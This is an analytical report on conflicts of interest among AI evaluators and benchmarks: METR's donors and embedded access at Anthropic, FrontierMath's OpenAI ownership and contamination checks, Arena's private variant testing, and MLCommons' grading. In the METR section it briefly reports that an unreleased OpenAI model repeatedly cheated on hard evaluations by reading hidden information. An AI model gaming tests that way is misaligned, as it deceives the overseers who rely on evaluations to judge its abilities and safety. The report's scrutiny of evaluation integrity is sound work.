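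METR's conflict-of-interest policy promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the remaining ones in its assessments. METR first records the full details of any potential conflict among staff on an assessment, including how those staff contributed, and then applies a "reasonable person" test of whether an outsider would lose trust. The passage Bak-Coleman quotes is about staff, so he stretches it by applying it to donors' shareholdings.

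Some of METR's disclosures cover people who are not on staff. METR discloses on its *Holden Karnofsky* page that Karnofsky, a former unpaid adviser, is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Karnofsky also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the main philanthropic vehicle of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

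The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage directs, has made a different choice about donations from AI company employees. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026. *Fortune* reported that its donors included Halcyon Futures, Coefficient Giving, Fathom (the non-profit that Andrew Freedman runs) and the AI Underwriting Company, as well as current and former employees of frontier AI companies below executive level. Employees who want more scrutiny of their employer are plausible donors to an auditing institute, and they may know better than anyone what needs auditing. They are also likely to own shares in the companies that AVERI wants auditors to examine.

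### The donor-network argument

Bak-Coleman's first post, of 28 November 2026, describes this wider network as one in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up organisations that call themselves independent evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. He argues that placing a non-profit between a donor and an evaluator does not necessarily cut off the donor's influence. He expects people to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees have sold their shares. He answers that he is criticising the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

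The ties he names are of different kinds. Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter also lists him as a co-founder of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which gave money to AVERI. These ties between evaluators could lead several groups to share the same blind spots, and they weaken the idea that METR and Transluce would check each other, but they give no AI developer influence over either.

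Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, is a former OpenAI adviser. Hedley also directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds appear on METR's list of donors. Karnofsky's tie was closer than either of these because it combined a family relationship, a large financial interest and an unpaid advisory role that has since ended.

A more aggressive version of the argument had already spread in September. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claimed in a post with nearly five million views that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. It later put the donated stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. Moskovitz replied that the couple's foundation holds all the shares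 and that he and Tuna do not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that his organisation did not receive the shares.

Parts of the chain are hard to confirm. METR's list names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, although it ends with thanks to "many others". The latest tax filing from Good Ventures, which reports $10.1 billion in assets, does not name Anthropic. That proves little, because the filing groups private holdings into general categories.

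At Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% of the company is worth about $7.7 billion. If the chain is real, a 10% fall in the value of that stake would cost the foundation about $770 million, more than ten times METR's recent commitments. Moskovitz's reply deals with personal gain, but a foundation also has reasons to care about the size of its endowment. An evaluator that knew where its money came from might hesitate to publish something that could lower Anthropic's share price, even if no donor raised the subject.

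It is much less clear what such a donor would want METR to find. In November METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That finding would worry people who fear losing control of AI but help anyone selling shares in Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public. Bass accuses Anthropic of profiting from both frightening stories about AI and favourable safety reviews, and on that theory almost any finding would look like evidence of bias. A fairer test would be to have METR and an evaluator with quite different donors examine the same model under the same terms and compare their conclusions. Consistent differences would not be enough to show bias, because the two groups might also differ in skill.

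### What METR can say in reply

METR's best reply to concerns about its funding is that no company can reward it for a lenient finding or withhold a fee after a harsh one. A donor could decline to renew a grant, but METR has many donors with different interests, and none of the gifts described above depends on what METR concludes. This arrangement is better than having a client hire the evaluator directly, but it does less to address Bak-Coleman's worry that many of the donors and staff come from the same circle.

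The shortage of expertise that partly excuses AEF-1's leniency also affects METR. Barnes told Business Insider that METR had struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised.

METR has also published criticism of the companies that give it access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the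 company's early warning threshold. METR also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model repeatedly cheated on difficult evaluations by reading hidden information.

These findings make full capture unlikely, because a captured evaluator would have had little reason to look for a miscounted survey response. They are weaker evidence against a milder bias, since an evaluator can criticise a company's reasoning in detail and still be generous on the question that matters most to the company. In both reviews of Anthropic, METR mainly criticised the evidence and the thresholds. It agreed with the company that the immediate risk was low, and that judgement may have been correct.

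### From a pledge to a desk in the office

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei named METR as an example of such an evaluator, immediately committed Anthropic to the step, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks.

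Within days, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR was too close to Anthropic, had too few staff, and held only authority that Anthropic could revoke. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and that by this standard METR might have to recuse itself. The point about revocation is the strongest of the three, because METR gets its powers from Anthropic. Bank supervisors get theirs from the law, so a bank that dislikes a report cannot remove them.

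The AI Evaluator Forum's letter followed on 18 September, with more than 100 signatories. It welcomed calls for embedding by company leaders, among them Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, and set out five conditions. The conditions on ownership, payment and editorial control appeared in the account of AEF-1. The others would make companies

- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff;
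- allow evaluators to speak promptly and without filtering to the company's board, and to publish their findings and evidence;
- protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- give them the same access as highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The letter's signatories included the university researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, as well as the heads of several evaluation organisations that could expect work under such a scheme. The letter's section on retaliation mentions lawsuits and funding, but proposes no specific protection against a company withdrawing access after a critical report. This would surely be retaliation in the ordinary sense, and it is the most likely penalty for an evaluator that already takes no company money.

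Government has so far done little to compel companies to grant access. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) have agreed with the White House to arrange independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The agreement is voluntary, so an evaluator could not use it to force a company to grant access. OpenAI promised its own version of embedding, and in November it named Goodfire as an embedded assessor.

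Anthropic's arrangement is the most fully described. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company has given up its right to block METR's assessments but may ask METR to remove material in narrowly defined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may then publicly describe the kind of material it removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified.

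METR is so far the only evaluator at the top of a three-tier system. SecureBio is at the bottom tier.

| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest tier (SecureBio and others) | Narrow reviews | Needs Anthropic's permission |
| Anthropic's middle tier | More information | No approval needed |
| Anthropic's top tier (METR) | Close to an employee's | No approval needed; removals in narrow categories |
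| METR's study of acceleration, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
| The Forum's September letter | Equal to highly privileged employees' | Findings and evidence, with temporary redactions for listed interests |

The rule for the lowest tier is troubling because, if a company can stop an evaluator from publishing, readers see only the reviews it chose to release and can learn little from a run of reassuring results. Suppose three of ten reviews find something serious. If the company allows publication of nine in ten reassuring reviews and one in three serious ones, readers can expect to see about six reassuring reports and one serious one. Even if the evaluators wrote every published report honestly, the overall picture would be too favourable. Publishing a list of all reviews begun, including those that Anthropic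 kept private, would largely solve this.

METR does not accept company money, so its donors presumably pay the salaries of the six embedded researchers. This keeps the company from paying its own evaluators, but it means philanthropists are subsidising the oversight of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The arrangement is also hard to repeat elsewhere. Placing six researchers at each of the six companies that signed the White House agreement would take 36 people, and The Indian Express described METR as a 30-person organisation. Other evaluators will have to fill most of those places, and if donors cannot pay them all, the money will have to come from the companies, a levy on the industry or the state.

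Embedding may also create new ties. People who share an office for months come to like each other, or at least to see each other's point of view, and a company that treats its evaluators as colleagues will probably consider them when it has a vacancy. Rotating the researchers among companies would limit this, but they would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes embedding worthwhile.

### What METR could show of its work on Anthropic

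METR's study of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up ran from 12 August to 29 October, under an earlier agreement separate from the embedding. It shows what an evaluator can learn from deep access and how that access may limit the evidence made public. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes METR's report at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and documents on research done by AI. It also interviewed about 15 key staff, within an agreed scope that left out particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

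METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged more broadly that capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. It gave very little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, a figure that an evaluator trying to flatter the company or frighten the public could have emphasized.

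The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including its analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR could not prevent this, but its agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. METR acknowledged that the public version was not transparent about the evidence and left readers relying on its judgement more than is ideal. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR's team had some internal disagreements and uncertainty about the results.

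In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish also promised, while discussing the report, Anthropic's own analysis of the speed-up within weeks. That analysis would help but would not replace the missing evidence, because Anthropic would again be choosing what to show.

These redactions make METR's other disclosures matter more, including the one about the evaluator in job talks with Anthropic. A sceptical reader could check that person's work if the evidence were public, and might find nothing wrong with it, but most of the important evidence has been removed, so the reader has to trust the people who saw it. METR could reduce this problem by saying which parts the evaluator worked on and having a colleague without ties redo them. Its own test already calls for a written record of how conflicted staff contributed.

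Anthropic also supplied the index behind the headline figure, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed that the two knew more than anyone else about measuring the acceleration, so it would have been foolish to refuse their help. But an evaluator in this position can reach its own conclusions and still depend on the company for the data, the index and some of the calculations.

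The new embedding terms would probably have produced a more open report, though that depends on how Anthropic reads them. A right to remove narrow categories is much weaker than a right to remove anything non-public, but some details McCandlish wanted to keep from competitors might count as model architecture. The Forum's letter would allow temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, which could cover much of the same material. The time limit is useful because facts about how a company trained its models in 2026 should lose much of their commercial value within a few years, and outsiders could then check whether METR had read the evidence correctly.

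### Designing a test and being able to run it

The most systematic account of this kind of dependence, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), covers a different group of evaluators. It distinguishes design authority from infrastructure authority. Design authority is control over what an evaluation tests and how, including what counts as harm and how to score the answers. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on. An evaluator may have a lot of design authority but almost no infrastructure authority.

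Under Adan and colleagues' broad definition of independence, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or whoever supplies the infrastructure. They must also be able to run and repeat their tests, and to keep doing so over time. AEF-1 covers whether a particular evaluation met minimum conditions, whereas Adan and colleagues consider whether an evaluator's circumstances allow it to meet such conditions at all.

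They searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and kept 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

| Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
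|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, wholly or partly | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| African teams | Outsiders | 3 | Partial |
| African teams | No models run | 2 | Limited to critique or analysis |
| African teams | Partly African teams | 1 | Partial |
| African teams | African teams | 2 | High |

Of these projects, Uhura, a benchmark designed by the African research community Masakhane, is in the position most like that of an AI safety evaluator. Its designers tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic through the companies' commercial interfaces, using free credits from OpenAI, and several contributors were affiliated with a model provider. The designers chose the tasks, but they could not examine the models' internals and had no documented right to more credits when new models came out. IrokoBench, another benchmark, relied on five separate short-term sources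 of computing. The two projects with high independence were modest. Sunbird AI, in Uganda, used a foundation grant to pay for computing, and the South African team behind SAfriSenti used its institution's hardware and some rented cloud capacity.

National income cannot be the whole explanation for this. Adan and colleagues also coded the roles of ten members, most of them from rich countries, in three joint testing exercises run by the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But no document shows Kenya running a model in any exercise, and none shows Canada, a rich country, doing so either. The documents do not show, however, whether either country wanted a larger role.

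The joint exercises also suggest how control of the infrastructure might affect accuracy. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes leading the exercise. Adan and colleagues caution that their records cannot show that the division of authority caused the errors.

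No project achieved more than partial independence through design authority alone. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical result. The coding describes what evaluators could do, not whether the dependent ones softened their findings.

Their coding rule is still useful for understanding METR. An evaluator holds infrastructure authority if it controls a resource for the funded period and the provider cannot withdraw it at will. Philanthropic grants therefore count as the evaluator's own, and credits from a provider count as partly its own. By this rule, METR's donations are its own for as long as each grant lasts, and its free tokens are partly its own, but Anthropic controls METR's access to its unreleased models and internal data.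 METR has far more money than Sunbird AI, but for its most important work its position is closer to Uhura's, because more money would not give it the right to access those models and data again.

Adan and colleagues recommend that developers offer renewable access over several years, including access to model internals when an evaluation needs it. For embedded evaluators, this could mean a fixed-term contract with a short list of reasons for ending it early and an outside body to decide disputes. The company would still choose whom to invite, but it would find it harder to remove an evaluator between the draft report and the published one, when the temptation to do so is likely to be greatest.

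## FrontierMath and Arena: funding and privileged access in benchmarks

METR needs access to companies' models, but with benchmarks, companies also want access to the test. A developer that sees the questions early can practise on them, and one that can take the test many times can choose to publish only its best result. Early access caused problems at FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, and repeated attempts caused problems in Arena's rankings.

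### How a benchmark becomes a standard

A benchmark can become a standard without a committee adopting it. A developer quotes its model's score at a launch, journalists repeat the figure, rivals feel obliged to quote their own scores, and buyers begin to compare models on the benchmark. Dave and colleagues observe that lasting benchmarks also define what counts as progress, so they steer research as well as measure it.

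A benchmark's owner gains when others cite its results. In August 2026 Vals AI, which tests models on professional work, raised $40 million at a $400 million valuation in a round led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. In its announcement, Vals AI pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had cited its results in their model cards (the documents that accompany new models), and that large businesses used Vals to choose between models. Andreessen Horowitz's *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argued that public test sets leak into training data or become targets for developers.

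Developers can choose benchmarks that make their models look good, so benchmark companies have some reason to keep developers happy. Buyers want accurate scores, and the more of a benchmark company's revenue comes from buyers, the stronger its incentive to provide accurate scores.

### What OpenAI bought

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for FrontierMath and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Under the arrangement Epoch described in January 2025, OpenAI could see every problem and all the solutions except those to a planned set of 50. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

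Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved over 25% of the problems, whereas no earlier model had solved more than about 2%. Epoch then acknowledged OpenAI's support but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

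Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that those details came out in January, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributing mathematicians had not been informed. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work, but Epoch did not tell many of them. OpenAI's terms explain why the public did not know, but Epoch was responsible for not telling the mathematicians. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to disclose both publicly.

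### Secrecy, contamination and ownership

Critics tended to conflate several complaints. The secrecy wronged the mathematicians, some of whom might have refused the work or asked for more money. It also kept people who read about o3's score in December from knowing that OpenAI had most of the answers. However, secrecy alone does not make a score inaccurate.

A score is contaminated if the model has in some way learned from the test. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had not responded when Meyer asked whether it had used its access in training o3. A promise not to train on the problems would not stop a developer from running several versions of a model on them and continuing to develop whichever does best.

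In Epoch's own test in April 2025, o3 scored about 10%, compared with OpenAI's 25%. There are innocent explanations for the gap. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the one it released. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used better supporting software and may have tested o3 on an earlier set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290.

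Better evidence comes from comparing problems that OpenAI could see with problems that Epoch held back. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, objected that the planned set of 50 would not be a real holdout because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to answer them. (He also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.) His objection still applies to the 53 held-out problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3, but not to 20 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, a later and harder set. OpenAI has seen neither the questions nor the answers for those 20.

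Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models. The figures below come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

| Model and problem set | Solved, where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 (two runs combined) | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
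| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, which is the opposite of what contamination would produce. Epoch concluded that GPT-5.2 Pro showed no evidence of overfitting. That seems fair, but the held-out problems may be easier, which could hide a modest advantage from OpenAI's access to the others.

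On Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the opposite direction. Epoch notes that it is not statistically significant. But with only 53 held-out problems, the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about plus or minus 15 points, so the result is consistent with anything from no advantage to a 25-point advantage. Epoch could estimate how much of the gap comes from the difficulty of the problems by splitting a Google or Anthropic model's scores in the same way. Neither company has OpenAI's access, so any gap in their models' scores should reflect difficulty, and Epoch could subtract it from OpenAI's gap.

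The evidence therefore does not show that access raised any score, and it makes large-scale cheating on Tier 4 unlikely. However, none of these comparisons includes o3, the model that the dispute was originally about.

OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath would be a problem even if OpenAI had never misused its access. OpenAI can study its own failures problem by problem, while its rivals learn little more than their total scores. Outside mathematicians also need OpenAI's permission to check the problems, which contained many mistakes.

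### How Epoch runs FrontierMath now

In June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 135 problems and dropped 12, leaving 338. These ordinary mistakes probably threatened the accuracy of the scores more than anything yet shown about contamination. They might also help detect contamination. If a model had repeatedly given a wrong official answer that no natural line of reasoning leads to, it would be fair to suspect that the model had seen the answer key.

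FrontierMath's page now carries a notice of OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to its *Funders* page. The page also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. One of the 2026 projects with OpenAI is an audit of FrontierMath's data, so OpenAI may have helped correct the answer key, in which it has the most at stake.

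Epoch also invests some of its funds in a diversified portfolio that includes AI and semiconductor shares. This gives it little reason to favour one developer over another, but some reason to welcome impressive results from all of them.

Epoch's newer contracts look better. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published every result. These included an embarrassing score of 2% on Tier 4, although technical faults affected some of the answers.

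In July 2026 Epoch launched a separate benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that Epoch alone owns this benchmark. Nobody has the solutions, so none can leak, and a program called a verifier checks each proposed answer. Anyone can buy access to the verifiers, though OpenAI was the only buyer at launch. Buyers can make unlimited attempts, but that matters much less here because a correct solution to an open problem is valuable however many attempts failed before it.

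In 2026 Epoch was evaluating a Google DeepMind system on FrontierMath, even though Romer had written of the benchmark's "collapse" in January 2025. So at least one rival without OpenAI's access still considered a FrontierMath score worth having. This is some evidence that developers trust the benchmark, but very little evidence that mathematicians or the public do.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

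Arena, previously called LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, started in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Arena then fits a statistical model, known as Bradley–Terry, to all these battles. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of battles, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%. The software calculates the ratings that best fit the recorded votes. It can compare two models that have never faced each other by using their results against shared opponents. The method assumes that the recorded results are a fair sample of each model's performance.

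Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that they were not. The researchers examined two million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Most of them worked at Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared in few battles. They disclosed this conflict of interest, and their data still deserve attention.

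Singh and colleagues' best-known finding was that developers could test several unreleased variants under false names and publish only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate ranking for vision models. Google tested ten, and Amazon tested seven, according to The Decoder. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

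Large developers also received more data. OpenAI and Google received an estimated 20.4% and 19.2% of all Arena data from their models' battles, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7%. A model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of battles in a single day, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

These data can be useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena later pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

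### Why the best of several scores is too high

Each rating contains some random error. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is roughly 347/√n points after n votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. This estimate ignores ties and errors in the opponents' ratings.

Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model and publishes the highest score. The more copies it submits, the luckier the luckiest one will be. On average the published rating will exceed the true one by these amounts:

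| Identical copies tested | Excess with 1,000 votes each | Excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of a small Cohere model to the Arena. They scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can choose which score to publish can use noise alone to get a higher ranking.

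The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants of differing quality and reported a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, although a summary in the same paper still gives 100 points from ten. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how much the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this arbitrarily. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. LMArena's figure is therefore more convincing as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

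But real variants also differ in style and quality, and private testing lets a developer find the one that Arena's voters like best. Arena considers this a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers identify their best model, but this is true only if the voters' preferences match what other users need.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta tested that assumption in April 2025, when it promoted the Arena score of a Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that the promoted model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of that model's battles and added the released version to its leaderboard, where The Decoder reported that it did significantly worse.

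More votes would have measured the customised model more precisely, but they would not have solved this problem because buyers could not get that model. The episode is the clearest evidence in either case that a prominent score misrepresented a product. Meta was responsible for the misleading claim, though Arena's rules had not prevented it.

### Arena's reply and its current rules

LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year. It also promised to state explicitly that everyone could test multiple variants, which suggests that some developers could reasonably have missed this.

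Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the rules as of April 2026. These rules follow only some of Singh and colleagues' advice.

| Recommendation | Arena's rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Only the developer sees it, and may withdraw a variant early |
| Cap the number of private variants, perhaps at three | No fixed cap, only the limits of Arena's capacity |
| Remove proprietary and open models at equal rates | No such requirement |
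| Give more battles to models with uncertain ratings | Mostly equal chances, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all the models removed | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena now directly addresses what Meta did by requiring a developer that offers a model on Arena before its general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

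A model that Arena tested anonymously before its release keeps a "preliminary" score until it has enough new votes. Arena's rules don't specify how many are enough or whether the earlier votes still count. If Arena added 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones, three-fifths of any boost the old score got from chance would remain in the rating. Discarding the old votes would remove that boost entirely.

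Arena now has commercial reasons to keep developers testing their models on it. It began as a side project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company, according to Contrary Research's *LMArena*. In May 2025 it announced $100 million in seed funding led by Andreessen Horowitz and UC Investments, which manages the university's investments. Andreessen Horowitz, which later led the Vals round, has also backed model developers including Mistral and xAI. The firm has a conflict of interest because it holds stakes in both the ranking and some of the companies ranked, though there is no sign that this has affected a rating.

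Arena's customers are a more direct concern. Sacra's *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, a note from an investment research firm, reports that developers on the public leaderboard also pay Arena for private evaluations, and that Arena has run more than 300 pre-release tests. This is close to the company-pays model. Users cast the votes, so Arena cannot easily sell a higher rating. But it can decide how many variants a customer may test and how much data the customer receives, which are the advantages Singh and colleagues criticized.

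### Safeguards for benchmarks

For FrontierMath, the simplest remedy would have been to disclose the funding at the time. Epoch could have refused any contract that let a sponsor hide its role, and the mathematicians could then have decided whether to take part knowing who was paying for the work. Disclosure would not have shown whether o3's score was sound. To check that, Epoch needed a held-out set that no funder could see, as it now has for Tier 4. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping such sets under strict access controls and outside the leading AI companies.

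The holdout also has to be large. To detect a ten-point advantage reliably, Epoch would need about 400 problems of each kind, which is more than the whole benchmark contains. A holdout of 20 problems can show that a model has memorised the answers, but it will usually miss a small advantage. Pooling results from many models would help somewhat.

Arena needs secret questions less because its users write new ones every day. It does need to give developers equal access in practice as well as in its rules. A small laboratory with one model gains little from permission to test 27 variants, so a cap on variants would help it more than permission for everyone to test many. Arena could also publish the number of variants tested beside each rating, so that readers could account for the luck that comes with testing more of them. This would cost Arena almost nothing, unless the developers who pay for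 private tests objected.

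## MLCommons, Appia and AIUC-1: standards from organisations that gain by their adoption

Arena makes money when developers pay to test their models on it. Organisations that write standards have a similar conflict of interest, because their income or influence grows as more companies adopt those standards. Bodies that promote their own green building ratings have long had this conflict. In AI, it affects consortia whose members make the products being tested, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that writes a standard, certifies companies against it and helps to insure them.

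### MLCommons

MLCommons became known for MLPerf, which tests how fast computers train and run AI models. It later added AILuminate, which grades how safely chatbots respond to dangerous requests. Members' fees fund the consortium. According to MLCommons' *Get Involved*, a company with 500 or more employees pays $90,000 to join plus $90,000 a year, and a company with 10 to 499 employees pays a fifth of that. The annual fee for large companies was $75,000 in 2024. University faculty join free and can vote.

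Non-profits and government bodies can't get a vote, even though a large, established one pays the same $90,000 joining fee and $90,000 a year as a company like Google. Voting members elect the board, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. A consumer organisation therefore has no vote in board elections, although its staff can join the AILuminate working group, which is open to non-members.

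In December 2025, eight of the ten board members listed in MLCommons' *Leadership* worked for companies, including Google, Meta, Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and Alibaba. The other two were a Harvard professor and an MLCommons staff member. One director, Ritika Borkar of Nvidia, has influenced the rules of MLPerf's training tests since 2018. She probably knows the subject as well as anyone, but her employer sells chips that those tests compare.

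Rivalry among board members gives MLPerf some protection against biased rules. A rule that favoured Nvidia's chips could cost Intel sales, so Intel's director would have a reason to object. Rivalry protects safety grades less, because every developer can get a good one at the same time. Google, Meta and Alibaba all make chatbots and would benefit from a lower pass mark, and none has an obvious reason to oppose it.

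The AILuminate benchmark uses software to send a chatbot thousands of prompts on subjects such as violent crime and suicide, and to count the answers that break the benchmark's rules. Four of its five grades depend on how the chatbot compares with a reference built from small open-weight models. A chatbot is "Good" if it breaks the rules between half and one and a half times as often as the reference, "Very Good" if less often than that, and "Fair" or "Poor" if more often. The fifth grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold of fewer than one violation per 1,000 answers.

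MLCommons grades its members' models. The first results, in December 2024, included models from Google and Meta, and no model was rated "Excellent".

Grading could most easily become lenient through the choice of reference. Suppose the reference breaks the rules in 4% of its answers. A chatbot that breaks them in 5% is then "Good". If MLCommons switched to a reference that breaks them in 2%, the same chatbot would have two and a half times the reference's rate and would drop to "Fair". Whoever chooses the reference needs to be at least as independent as the people who write the prompts.

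### The Appia Foundation

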